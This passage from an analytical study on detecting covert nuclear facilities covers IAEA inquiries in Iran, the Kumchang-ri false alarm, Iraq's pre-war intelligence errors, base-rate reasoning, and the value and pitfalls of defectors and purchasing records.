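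The agency also pursued leads about other sites, including some leads from the nuclear archive that Israel had seized. In 2020, after months of refusal, Iran let inspectors take samples at Varamin and Marivan, where they found processed uranium too. At a third site, Lavisan-Shian, Iran had demolished the buildings and removed the soil in 2003 and 2004, leaving little to sample. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad had all belonged to an undeclared, organised nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. It judged that Iran had used Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018 to store material or heavily contaminated equipment from the program.

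In June 2025 the IAEA's board formally found Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated with this inquiry. On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) says that 23 of the board's 35 members voted in favour. China, Russia and Niger voted against, eight members abstained, and one could not vote because it had not paid its dues. The traces may support the Western suspicion that Iran had a secret weapons program until 2003, but they provide little evidence of what Iran is doing now.

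Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry blamed the alleged non-compliance on American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which the board made on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel's first strikes. The argument is stronger for inspectors' access since then. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'* reports that Iran's ambassador in Vienna said continuing air strikes made safe inspections "materially impossible". But Iran had already suspended cooperation with the agency by law in late June 2025, about eight months before the latest war began on 28 February 2026.

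The referral could lead to sanctions, but China and Russia can veto them. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). If Iran's newest declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan, has already handled uranium and inspectors eventually get in, wipe samples could show whether Iran has enriched uranium there and to what level.

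## False alarms: Kumchang-ri and Iraq in 2002–2003

American intelligence agencies were right about Natanz, al-Kibar and Fordow, but they also raised false alarms. In 1998, some of their analysts mistook Kumchang-ri, a tunnel complex in North Korea, for a secret reactor site. In 2002, most of the agencies wrongly believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Satellites had photographed real construction in both countries, but analysts misjudged its purpose.

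### A large hole near Yongbyon

Kumchang-ri is a village in the hills of north-western North Korea. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's site profile, *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, dates satellite photographs of tunnels and pipelines there to 1989. Analysts became more suspicious when they learned that the military construction crew that had built the Yongbyon nuclear centre was working at the site. Some thought, based on the heaps of excavated earth, that the underground space was big enough for a reactor, a reprocessing plant or both.

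Either would have broken the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal in which North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, so American intelligence began searching the rest of the country for hidden work. In *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, Froscher (2019), a retired CIA analyst, calls this fundamentally harder than watching a known site. He warns that people who firmly believe in secret activity are likely to find it even where there is none. The director of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had told Congress in 1994 that North Korea would continue its weapons program whatever it signed.

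On 17 August 1998 the New York Times reported that American agencies had found a huge underground complex in North Korea, which they believed was the centre of a revived weapons program. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998), a digest of that day's news on Korea, reports that satellite photographs showed a large work site where thousands of people were tunnelling into a mountainside. The claim that North Korea intended to put a reactor and a reprocessing centre there came instead from "other intelligence", which officials would not describe. They thought the project would take two to six years to complete and had no evidence that anyone had begun pouring concrete for either plant. The Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* added that national security officials had reached no conclusions about the project.

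South Korean claims were more specific. *Kumchangni*, a Federation of American Scientists page, cites reports of a high-voltage wire around an artificial lake, a large military guard, and a 400,000-cubic-metre excavation that could hold a 200-megawatt reactor. In October an opposition politician, Kim Deog-ryong, said that North Korea would soon be able to make plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. He took the presence of elite engineers, electrical wiring and a dam as proof that the site was nuclear, but an underground arms factory might need all three. The reported volume was also ambiguous, since it equals about six kilometres of tunnel eight metres wide and eight metres high.

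American analysts disagreed about the same evidence. Sandy Berger, then the national security adviser, recalled in an interview quoted by CNN (2013) that the DIA was "adamant". Its analysts said they could see the kind of roads such a plant would have, and that the hole was "perfectly suited for a nuclear reactor". Another senior official could easily think of innocent explanations for almost everything the DIA pointed to. A former official complained that the agency dropped more caveats as its findings reached more senior people.

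One report from the time, the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August, 1998* (1998), contradicts this picture of the DIA. It cites a source who said the agency's experts had cautiously concluded that the tunnels might have an industrial or military purpose unrelated to nuclear weapons. Perhaps the experts disagreed with their superiors, or the agency became more confident later. Berger was speaking nine years after the events, but other officials remembered the DIA's certainty too, so his account is probably right about what the White House heard.

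Quinones (1998), a former State Department official who had made 13 trips to North Korea, gave the best public reason for doubt at the time. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, he explained that the country had put many factories and most of its military installations underground because of American bombing in the Korean War. While living at Yongbyon, he had heard explosions inside a nearby mountain and concluded that soldiers were building bunkers for anti-aircraft weapons. At a mountain resort, he had seen thousands of workers digging an exhibition hall for gifts to Kim Jong Il, then the country's leader.

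Quinones had also flown close to the reported site by helicopter and noticed nothing unusual, but he had flown over the wrong area. The newspapers had placed the site 40 kilometres north-east of Yongbyon, and Kumchang-ri is to the north-west. His broader argument, which did not depend on the flight, was that in a country with so many tunnels, satellite pictures could support only an educated guess, and somebody needed to go and look.

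### Bargaining for access

North Korea denied that the site was nuclear and said it served national security purposes. When the American envoy Charles Kartman asked for unrestricted access, North Korea wanted compensation, reportedly as much as $300 million, if the suspicions proved unfounded. Kartman said the United States and South Korea saw "compelling evidence" of nuclear-related activities, according to The Independent's *Koreans refuse access to `reactor'*.

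By mid-December North Korea had dropped its demand for cash. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Move Closer on Site Access* reports that American officials publicly denied any link between food aid and politics, but clearly connected food with access when speaking anonymously to reporters.

On 16 March 1999, the two governments agreed that North Korea would admit an American team in May and allow further visits, while the United States would start a project to improve potato growing. The joint statement did not specify an amount of food in return for the visit, and later accounts give different figures. CNN reports 100,000 tonnes of potatoes, probably confusing the potato project with a shipment of other food. Froscher reports 400,000 tonnes of food aid.

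Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* reports that Washington announced 100,000 tonnes of food six days after the deal. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports a further 400,000 tonnes, announced the day before the team's trip began, and a total of 600,000 for the year. The timing supports Republican congressman Benjamin Gilman's complaint that the agreement "smacks of a 'food-for-access' deal" (Los Angeles Times, 1999). But North Korea was suffering a famine, and the United States had given it 500,000 tonnes in 1998 without gaining access to the tunnels. The visit may therefore have brought North Korea as little as 100,000 tonnes of extra food.

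### Three days underground

Fourteen Americans, including technical experts, visited Kumchang-ri from 20 to 22 May 1999. According to the official statement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they toured the site with the local official in charge, then spent two days crossing the tunnels repeatedly on a route of their own choosing. They measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex and saw no attempt to hide any of it. Workers had almost finished digging, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. Above ground, the team saw an electrical substation and unfinished dams, so the reports of power and water supplies had been accurate.

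The US government reported on 25 June that Kumchang-ri contained neither a plutonium reactor nor a reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. It concluded that the size and layout of the tunnels made them unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, especially a graphite-moderated one like Yongbyon's. It was more guarded about reprocessing, calling the site "not well designed" for that purpose. It also noted that North Korea could adapt the tunnels with substantial modifications.

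Satellite images had shown more vehicles and people at the site, so sceptics suggested that North Korea had removed equipment before the team arrived. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, replied that the builders had not reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would be present. This is a good answer to the sceptics, but it also means that the empty tunnels are only weak evidence against a planned reactor. The measurements of the tunnels are much stronger evidence, because North Korea could have removed machines quickly but could not have turned a reactor cavern into a set of unsuitable tunnels.

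An American team returned in May 2000 with unhampered access and found the complex unfinished, empty and unchanged, according to the State Department (2000).

Nobody outside North Korea has established what the tunnels were for, and NTI's profile still lists the site as nuclear storage, with its status unknown. Gary Samore, who handled non-proliferation at the White House, later said that the layout suited neither plutonium production nor enrichment and that the site "was not nuclear-related". His claim goes beyond the published findings, which do not mention enrichment, but those findings are enough to show that the suspicion of a reactor or reprocessing plant was a false alarm. Samore, who had urged Berger to take the suspicion seriously, called this "the biggest mistake I made in my career as a civil servant".

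### New buildings at old sites in Iraq

After the 1991 war, the IAEA destroyed or removed what it found of Iraq's nuclear weapons program. Its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and stayed away for nearly four years. The agency kept studying satellite images of the country, but in an April 2003 report it called this "no substitute for on-site inspections" (IAEA 2003).

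In October 2002 American intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. Most of them judged that Iraq had begun rebuilding its nuclear program after the inspectors left, although the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. The majority relied mainly on Iraq's purchases, especially of aluminium tubes that they thought were for centrifuges, and cited activity at several suspected nuclear sites as supporting evidence.

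President George W. Bush said the same month that satellite photographs showed Iraq rebuilding at sites that had once been part of its nuclear program. The photographs did show new construction there, but any nuclear purpose had to be inferred from the sites' history. Iraq had good reasons to reuse old industrial sites for other work, since they already had roads, power and staff, and several had lost buildings to bombing.

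Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case against Iraq to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He used satellite photographs mainly as evidence of chemical weapons and missiles, while his nuclear argument rested on Iraq's purchases of aluminum tubes and other items. In photographs of a munitions depot, he identified a truck as a decontamination vehicle, kept there in case chemical weapons leaked. Nine days later, Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors for chemical and biological weapons, told the council that the two images of the depot were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions between them could just as easily have been routine.

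Nuclear inspectors could test the inference about the new buildings by going inside. They had returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 and used satellite images to decide where to go. In his statement to the Security Council on 27 January 2003, published by the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei said they had inspected all the buildings that the images showed as new or modified over the previous four years. They found no sign of renewed nuclear work in any of them. On 7 March he told the council that three months of intrusive inspections had produced no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons program, according to the United Nations. That was still the agency's position when its inspectors left on 17 March, according to UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*. The American-led invasion began three days later.

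ElBaradei's inspectors could rule out nuclear work only in the places they had visited, and could have missed a small centrifuge hall in an old factory that had not changed on the outside. He had asked for more time. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country with far more freedom. It found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its ability to produce nuclear weapons after 1991, according to the WMD Commission, which Bush set up to investigate the intelligence failure. In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee found that the evidence did not support most of the estimate's main judgements. In 2005 the commission told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements on Iraq's weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported.

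Satellite images were therefore a minor cause of the nuclear error. They correctly showed where Iraq had built and gave inspectors a useful list of places to check.

### More photographs and more trucks

The commission's main criticisms of imagery concerned chemical weapons. Analysts had treated "Samarra-type" tanker trucks as a sign that a site handled chemical weapons. When they saw these trucks and related activity at suspected sites, they concluded that Iraq had resumed production. The commission considered the trucks far too ambiguous to support that conclusion.

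Analysts also thought activity at the suspected chemical sites was increasing. The commission pointed out that satellites had been photographing the sites more often, which may have explained the apparent increase.

Suppose tanker trucks visit a depot on three days in every thirty. If a satellite photographs the depot on five randomly chosen days one month, it will catch the trucks an average of 0.5 times. If it photographs the depot on twenty days the next month, the average rises to two. An analyst who counts sightings will report that activity has quadrupled, although the trucks are coming as often as before. Dividing the number of sightings by the number of photographs avoids this mistake, because the result averages one in ten in both months. But the analyst must then know how many photographs showed nothing, and the commission found that the people who ran the satellites had not adequately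 explained the limits of their collection to the analysts.

The commission wrote only that more frequent photography "may" have caused the apparent increase, so it did not establish how much of the increase was false. Its finding also does not explain the nuclear estimate, which relied mainly on purchases. Analysts could make the same mistake at any suspected nuclear site. Sceptics pointed to extra traffic at Kumchang-ri before the American visit, but satellites were probably photographing the site more often than usual. Radar images taken on a regular schedule, such as those of Pickaxe Mountain, make this mistake less likely.

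### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Even a careful analyst who makes none of these mistakes will raise many false alarms when searching for something rare. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the reason. Let *R* mean that a site is a real covert facility, and *F* that a test flags it as one. Then:

P(*R* given *F*) = P(*F* given *R*) × P(*R*) ÷ [P(*F* given *R*) × P(*R*) + P(*F* given not *R*) × P(not *R*)]

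P(*R*) is the base rate, the share of tested sites that are real. P(*F* given *R*) is the detection rate, and P(*F* given not *R*) is the false-alarm rate.

Suppose that one suspicious site in 1,000 is real, and that analysts studying satellite images flag 90 per cent of real sites and 5 per cent of the others. The chance that a flagged site is real is:

0.9 × 0.001 ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

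In a search of 10,000 sites, ten would be real. The analysts would flag nine of them, along with about 500 of the 9,990 innocent sites, so about 2 per cent of the flagged sites would be real.

Now suppose that a tip from another source narrows the search to a group of sites of which one in ten is real. The same analysts, no better at reading images than before, get a very different result:

0.9 × 0.1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67

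| Base rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that a flagged site is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 5% | 67% |

Perfect detection barely helps, because nearly all the flagged sites are false alarms and detecting more real sites removes none of them. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth helps about as much as a tip that narrows the search to places where real sites are ten times as common. But the false-alarm rate is hard to lower with photographs of tunnels.

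These percentages are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many of North Korea's underground sites are nuclear, or how often analysts would mistake an arms factory for a reactor. The calculation still exposes a weakness in the DIA's reasoning. Even if the agency had been certain that North Korea had exactly one secret reactor, under one of 1,000 mountains, the base rate would have been one in 1,000, and a flagged mountain would have had only a 2 per cent chance of being the right one. Good reasons to think that a government is cheating are therefore only weak evidence about any particular site. The DIA's general suspicion did have some basis, since by the late 1990s, Froscher writes, there were reports that North Korea was getting centrifuge technology from Pakistan.

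The report about the construction crew was more useful because it concerned this particular site. If one in ten of the crew's projects had been nuclear, the report would have raised the base rate to one in ten and the final figure to 67 per cent. Analysts would then have had good reason to worry, but they would still have been wrong one time in three. But a military construction unit may have built dozens of ordinary bunkers for each nuclear plant.

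Several signs together can make a strong case if they are independent, meaning that an innocent site with one of them is no more likely to have the others. A flag in the example is 18 times as likely at a real site as at an innocent one (90 per cent against 5 per cent). Three independent flags would each multiply the odds by 18, raising the chance that a site is real from one in 1,000 to about 85 per cent. Roads, excavated rock, a power supply and water are not independent, because any big underground project is likely to have all of them. An analyst who treated three of these signs as independent might report 85 per cent when the true figure was close to 2 per cent.

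### The cost of being wrong

A defender of the DIA could reply that a false alarm does little harm if a visit can settle it. Kumchang-ri supports this quite well. Nine months after the suspicion became public, fourteen people spent three days in the tunnels and disproved it. The Los Angeles Times' *Crack in N. Korea's Door* estimated that the aid would cost considerably less than the $300 million North Korea had first demanded, and much of it fed people in a famine. If the site had held a reactor, ignoring it could have let North Korea make material for a bomb every year or so, so it can make sense to inspect a site that probably has no nuclear purpose.

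This works for a short list of suspects, but not for a national search. In the example with 10,000 sites, inspectors would have to make more than 500 visits to find nine real plants. The single visit to Kumchang-ri took months of negotiation. A government that receives food or money for opening an empty tunnel also has a reason to dig another suspicious one, which was roughly Gilman's worry.

The public accusation also caused political problems. Some members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil that the United States owed North Korea under the Agreed Framework, which could have ended the freeze at Yongbyon over an empty tunnel. According to CNN, the episode left many officials wary of later intelligence about North Korea. The next administration still confronted North Korea over enrichment in 2002, so the loss of trust may have been less damaging than it sounds.

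Inspectors visited the suspicious buildings in Iraq before the war, but their findings did not stop it. At Kumchang-ri, by contrast, the American government had sent its own experts and had a strong interest in preserving its agreement with North Korea. In Iraq in 2003, it would have had to believe an international agency over its own intelligence services, on an issue it had already used to argue for war.

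## Agents, defectors and purchasing records

At Kumchang-ri, American analysts had good pictures of the site but no reliable informant who knew what the tunnels were for. Someone who works on a secret program may know what a building is for, who runs it, how its rooms are laid out and what the government intends. Purchasing records can show what kind of machine a program is building. But informants can lie, misread what they have seen or know only their own part of the program, and purchasing records can be ambiguous because most industrial equipment has several uses.

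### A tailor, a hat and a spy plane

In July 1957 the CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt had to choose Siberian targets for the U-2, a high-flying American spy plane. He recalls in *Mission to Birch Woods* that the plane's best photographs covered a strip only five miles wide. The Americans wanted pictures because they knew so little about the region, but they had to know where a plant was before they could photograph it. Tomsk, which the Soviet Union had closed to foreigners in 1952, was at the limit of the U-2's range, so the pilot could not search the area for an atomic plant.

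Lowenhaupt had reports from three Germans who had lived near Tomsk. A blacksmith said that residents joked about renaming the town "Atomsk" and that he had heard of a secret underground plant to the north-east. The second man had heard of an enterprise that made fillings for atomic weapons, and had seen three smoking chimneys north of a railway station. His interrogator noted that he had a very poor memory and was preoccupied with emigrating to Canada.

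The third, a prisoner of war, had worked in 1949 as a tailor about 12 kilometres north of the city. Over eight days that spring, some 12,000 convicts passed through the washing and delousing station of a nearby camp and went to work in a fenced area near his workshop. He fitted uniforms for officers from the construction staff, and his supervisor told him that the area was to be an atomic energy plant.

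The CIA had also obtained a fur hat from a German who had recently lived in Tomsk. Its surface contained 50 parts per billion of uranium, slightly enriched in uranium-235. Laboratories found no uranium-236, so the uranium had not been through a reactor. Lowenhaupt concluded that the site was an enrichment plant and centred the target on the tailor's fence.

A U-2 photographed the site on 21 August 1957, confirming the location the tailor had given. The complex covered about 100 square kilometres and included gaseous diffusion buildings, as the hat had suggested, along with reactors, one of them already running, and an unfinished plutonium separation plant. Lowenhaupt had thought a reactor and its chemical plant unlikely, partly because tests of the hat found no plutonium or radioactive iodine, but the lack of these traces was poor evidence that the site only enriched uranium.

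The photographs could not show when each plant had started. In the spring of 1958 a defector who had served there in a military construction brigade supplied many of the dates and names.

One discovery that summer came from imagery without a tip. A U-2 on its way to other targets photographed a modern settlement of 20,000 people beside Lake Balkhash that the Americans had not known about. It turned out to be the headquarters of a missile test range.

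Honest witnesses could also be wrong. A refugee who had driven a bread truck to uranium plants in Central Asia drew maps that were accurate west of a bend in a river but had north and south swapped east of it. A defector codenamed Icarus reported that trainloads of mining equipment had gone to a site near Krasnoyarsk, and believed that the Soviet Union was mining uranium there. Bukharin lists the site as a plutonium production centre with facilities inside a mountain, so the equipment was probably for digging tunnels.

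Soviet security made such mistakes more likely by limiting what each person knew. Bukharin records that natural uranium had codenames such as lead, tar and bismuth, which varied between plants and changed periodically. The head of a plutonium purification shop did not know how much plutonium was in the boxes he sent out. Convicts who had built nuclear sites finished their sentences in remote camps, and discharged soldiers signed 25-year secrecy agreements. Bukharin credits overhead imagery with much of the American success, but concludes that the lack of reliable information from the ground left significant gaps.

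### An informant in Taiwan

Taiwan began secret work towards a nuclear weapon in 1966, two years after China's first test. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, published by the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that collects declassified documents, shows that American officials were suspicious long before they had an informant inside. In 1976 they protested about Taiwan's interest in reprocessing, and Taiwan promised to stop. In early 1977 inspectors noticed suspicious activities at Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, and in 1978 an American team saw signs of a secret enrichment program.

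Colonel Chang Hsien-yi led the institute's development of computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions. Cheung's CNN interview, *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, reports that Chang agreed to talk to the CIA in 1980 and became a regular informant in 1984. For the next four years he met a case officer every few months in safe houses around Taipei. He described recent projects, photographed sensitive documents and corroborated intelligence the agency already had.

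Chang could explain what Taiwan intended. Its leaders wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly but did not plan to keep a stockpile. Farley (2019), in *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*, puts the intended build time at a few months. Such a plan is very hard to detect from outside, because a laboratory can present most of the work as civil research and satellites cannot see a simulation code.

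In January 1988 the CIA flew Chang out of Taiwan on a false passport. Farley writes that American officials thought Chang's information was specific enough for Taiwanese intelligence to identify him as the source. Taiwan's president died a few days after the flight, and Washington pressed his successor to end the program. American specialists then dismantled a plutonium separation plant and oversaw the removal of heavy water and used reactor fuel.

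Accounts differ on how much the Americans learned from Chang. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), relaying a New York Times report, says Washington learned of the secret plant from him. In the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, Chang says he took no documents when he left, and that the Americans had all the evidence and only needed him to corroborate it. Both accounts can be true, because by 1988 the American evidence included four years of Chang's reports and photographs. He probably did much to identify the plant and prove its purpose, but suspicion of a weapons program predated his recruitment.

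Even a reliable source may misremember. The BBC reports that Chang began to question the program after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, but he had already been an informant for two years by then. CNN reports that Chernobyl strengthened a conviction he already held, which fits the dates better.

The CIA also depended heavily on this one man. If Taiwan had caught him in 1985, the Americans would still have had their suspicions, but much less evidence to counter Taiwan's denials.

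### Parts for Kahuta

Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta first attracted attention through its purchases. The engineer A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco. According to the Nuclear Museum, he took charge of the Kahuta laboratories in 1976. Pakistan could not yet make many of the parts, so its agents bought them in Europe and North America.

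One of the items was the inverter, a device that sets the frequency of an electric current and so controls the speed of a centrifuge's motor. In 1978 a British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric was supplying inverters to Pakistan, and that July a member of Parliament asked about the order. Textile mills also use inverters, so the order alone did not show that these were for centrifuges.

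A secret Foreign Office paper, described in the NonPro Archive's *Pages 2-4 from FCO 96949* (2023), discusses a more revealing part, the bellows. In a long centrifuge, this thin, flexible section of the spinning tube lets the tube bend slightly as it accelerates through speeds at which it vibrates strongly. The paper names the French company Calorstat as a potentially major supplier. The United States had already asked France to stop the sales, and the paper suggests that Britain should support the request.

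An order for bellows reveals more than an order for inverters because fewer factories need bellows. A buyer who orders both, along with vacuum pumps and high-strength steel, in matching quantities is probably building centrifuges, even if each item has an innocent use. The quantities also suggest how many centrifuges the buyer plans to build, but not where they will go. A state can hide the pattern by placing each order through a different trading company.

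According to the National Security Archive (2011), by late 1978 Britain and the United States were finding traces of secret Pakistani purchasing organisations, and they began a diplomatic campaign to block the sales. In January 1979 a State Department memorandum, *Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Saunders and Pickering, 1979), warned that Pakistan might be capable of a nuclear explosion within two to four years.

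The National Security Archive says that the CIA and the State Department discovered the centrifuge project "belatedly" in 1978, whereas the National Academies say that American intelligence identified Kahuta early, many years before Pakistan could make significant amounts of highly enriched uranium. The discovery came about two years after the purchases began, but well before Pakistan had a bomb. Early knowledge did not stop the plant, and Pakistan later used its uranium in weapons.

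Burr (2019), in *Maintain Impediments*, writes that it remains unclear how and when the American government learned of Khan's espionage. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in 1975 not to arrest Khan. If so, the agency knew Khan's name three years before it understood the program in 1978.

### The Khan network and Libya

Khan later sold centrifuge technology to other states, and Libya became one of his largest customers. The Butler review, a British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, reported in 2004 that British intelligence knew by April 2000 of sales of enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. George Tenet, the CIA's director, said that year that American spies had penetrated Khan's network over several years. Urs Tinner, a member whom the Americans had reportedly recruited,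 worked at a Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for Libya. He later said he had tipped off the CIA about a shipment.

In October 2003 American and British officials had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where searchers removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya soon let in American and British experts, and on 19 December it announced it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

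Penetrating the network clearly helped to end Libya's program, but it was not the only cause. Libya had approached British intelligence in March 2003, seven months before the seizure, and had long wanted relief from sanctions. The seizure probably mattered most as proof, since Libyan negotiators could no longer deny that their country was buying centrifuges. Much of Libya's equipment was still in boxes, where no satellite could have identified it.

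The WMD Commission later found that American agencies had judged fairly accurately what nuclear equipment Libya had obtained, but had been less successful in judging what Libya could do with it. Supplier records are a good guide to what a country has bought, but they don't show whether it has engineers who can make the equipment work.

The network sold Libya drawings for a nuclear weapon around the start of 2002, while the agencies were still watching it and letting it run. An earlier arrest might have prevented that sale, but it might also have left the Malaysian factory and some of the customers undiscovered.

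### Finding hidden stocks

Finished bombs and stored material are harder to find than plants. The National Academies call human intelligence "the surest way" to locate a secret store. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons with few staff and little maintenance, and the owner can move the contents in ordinary vans without an escort. Uranium and plutonium emit neutrons and gamma rays, but detectors pick these up only within about 100 metres, and shielding shortens that range.

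An insider could give an address that might otherwise take a citywide search with detectors to find. A detector with a range of 100 metres covers a circle of about 0.03 square kilometres, so searching a city of 700 square kilometres would take more than 22,000 measurements, even if the circles fitted together without overlapping and the owner used no shielding.

For the production of bomb material, however, the National Academies regard satellites, intercepted communications and other technical systems as the principal means of detection. They also think human sources are much more valuable against production than against stocks, because production involves many more people. If each participant independently has probability *p* of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is:

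1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person independently has a half per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 78 per cent for a program of 300 people, but only 5 per cent for a store known to ten. Human sources are therefore the best means of finding a store mainly because the other means are so poor. Assuming independence also overstates the chance of a leak, since fear of the same police force may silence everyone, and a leak helps only if it reaches somebody who believes it.

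The National Academies suggest laws that would require citizens to report violations to an international body and protect those who did. The IAEA can also ask for confidential interviews. Such measures would probably work best in open countries, since citizens of a police state have little reason to trust their government's promise of immunity.

Inspectors can use production records to check a country's declaration without relying on a leak. After South Africa gave up its six bombs, the IAEA recalculated its enrichment plant's daily output from the plant's records and interviewed former staff. The estimate matched the declared stock to within 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about 5 per cent. But South Africa cooperated fully and had a small program. In the United States, recorded plutonium production exceeds measured stocks and known losses by 2.8 tonnes. This is 350 significant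 quantities, each roughly enough for one bomb, so an audit of a large program could easily miss a few hidden bombs.

### Exiles and fabricators

The NCRI was right about a secret site at Natanz in 2002 but was less reliable later. In 2010 it announced that tunnels west of Tehran housed a secret enrichment plant. An American official replied that the United States had known about the site for years and had no reason to think it was nuclear. In 2015 the group said that Iran was enriching uranium beneath a compound in Tehran called Lavizan-3. Researchers traced the NCRI's photograph of a supposed radiation-proof door to the website of an Iranian safe manufacturer, and Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues found that the compound belonged to a company that made identity cards. No inspector has confirmed an enrichment plant at either place.

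The group wants to replace Iran's government, so it gains from any accusation that attracts attention. It had the same motive in 2002, but that did not make its claim about Natanz false. Analysts therefore have to test each claim separately, whatever the source's past record.

False testimony from Iraqi defectors damaged American assessments. An engineer codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The WMD Commission found that American agencies had based their pre-war conclusions about biological weapons almost entirely on him, and that he had made his story up. The agencies had been unable to question him properly because Germany controlled access to him.

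Another defector, linked to the exiled Iraqi National Congress, reported the possible construction of a new nuclear facility. The commission judged that he too was a fabricator but found that his report had a negligible effect on the overall assessment.

Governments can also misuse a truthful defector's testimony. Hussein Kamel revealed Iraq's crash bomb effort in 1995 and told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. Before the 2003 war, American officials continued to cite his disclosures about past programs but seldom mentioned what he said about the weapons' destruction.

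### Testing a tip and hiding its source

Analysts can test a tip by asking for details that satellite images can confirm but an outsider could not easily guess. Finding a guarded building at the stated address proves little, because a fabricator can choose one from a public map. The date when builders covered a particular pit is a better test, provided that no pictures of the pit have been published.

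Suppose an analyst thinks a source is equally likely to be genuine or a fabricator. A genuine source would describe a site's fence correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a fabricator with a map would do so 80 per cent of the time. A correct description then raises the chance that the source is genuine only from 50 to 53 per cent. If a fabricator would get the detail right only 10 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 90 per cent. The photographs of al-Kibar passed a demanding test of this kind when the windows and ventilation duct they showed matched the building seen from above.

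Checking a source's claims against satellite images works only if analysts accept the result when a claim fails. Curveball described trucks entering a building at Djerf al-Nadaf, near Baghdad, but satellite images showed a wall blocking their route. Some analysts suggested that the wall was temporary or part of an Iraqi deception. Either was possible, but by explaining away the contradiction, they lost their best opportunity to catch him lying.

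A government can base a public accusation on commercial images and keep its original source secret, as happened at Natanz. The British hid their codebreaking in a similar way in the Second World War. When codebreakers learned the route of an Axis supply convoy in the Mediterranean, the British often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to be seen near it before attacking, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft. The National Academies think commercial images could likewise protect a sensitive source when a government requests an inspection.

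A government may also credit a defector who is already safe to protect an informant still at work, or let an opposition group announce what the government's own spies found. Outsiders can rarely tell when this has happened, because secrecy often continues long after the program has ended. In 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of files from the criminal case against Tinner and his family. It said the files contained nuclear weapon designs, but critics suspected it also wanted to conceal the family's work for the CIA.

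## How often each method exposed a hidden facility

Counting cases is a fairer way to compare the methods than citing single successes, such as the reactor at Yongbyon for satellites or the tailor of Tomsk for spies. But the result depends heavily on which cases the count includes and which method gets the credit when several contributed.

### Coding rules

The main table below covers twelve sites that a state concealed and that turned out to be real, so it omits false alarms such as Kumchang-ri. Some, such as those in Israel and Pakistan, were not covert facilities in the strict sense. One was used for testing bombs rather than making material for them.

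The cue must have led a foreign government or the IAEA to investigate that particular site. A general suspicion of the country does not count, and neither does information that nobody acted on. A government that helped build the site does not count as a foreign government, because it knew about the site from the start.

Human sources here include anyone who passed on what they had seen or heard, such as a businessman or a military attaché. "Owner" means the state itself revealed or admitted what it had built. "Undisclosed" means a government knew about the facility but has not said how it found out.

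Each cell names the method that contributed most. A question mark means that published accounts conflict or that another method could reasonably be named instead. For those cells, the main count uses the account that outsiders can best check, so a declassified document takes priority over a recollection. "None" under proof means that nothing settled the matter for outsiders at the time. The delay runs from the start of construction until a foreign government had reason to suspect the site. Evidence is strong if it rests mainly on declassified documents or a participant's own account, medium if it rests on officials' statements or a mixture, and weak if governments have withheld the main facts.

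### Dimona, Kalahari, Yongbyon and Ain Oussera

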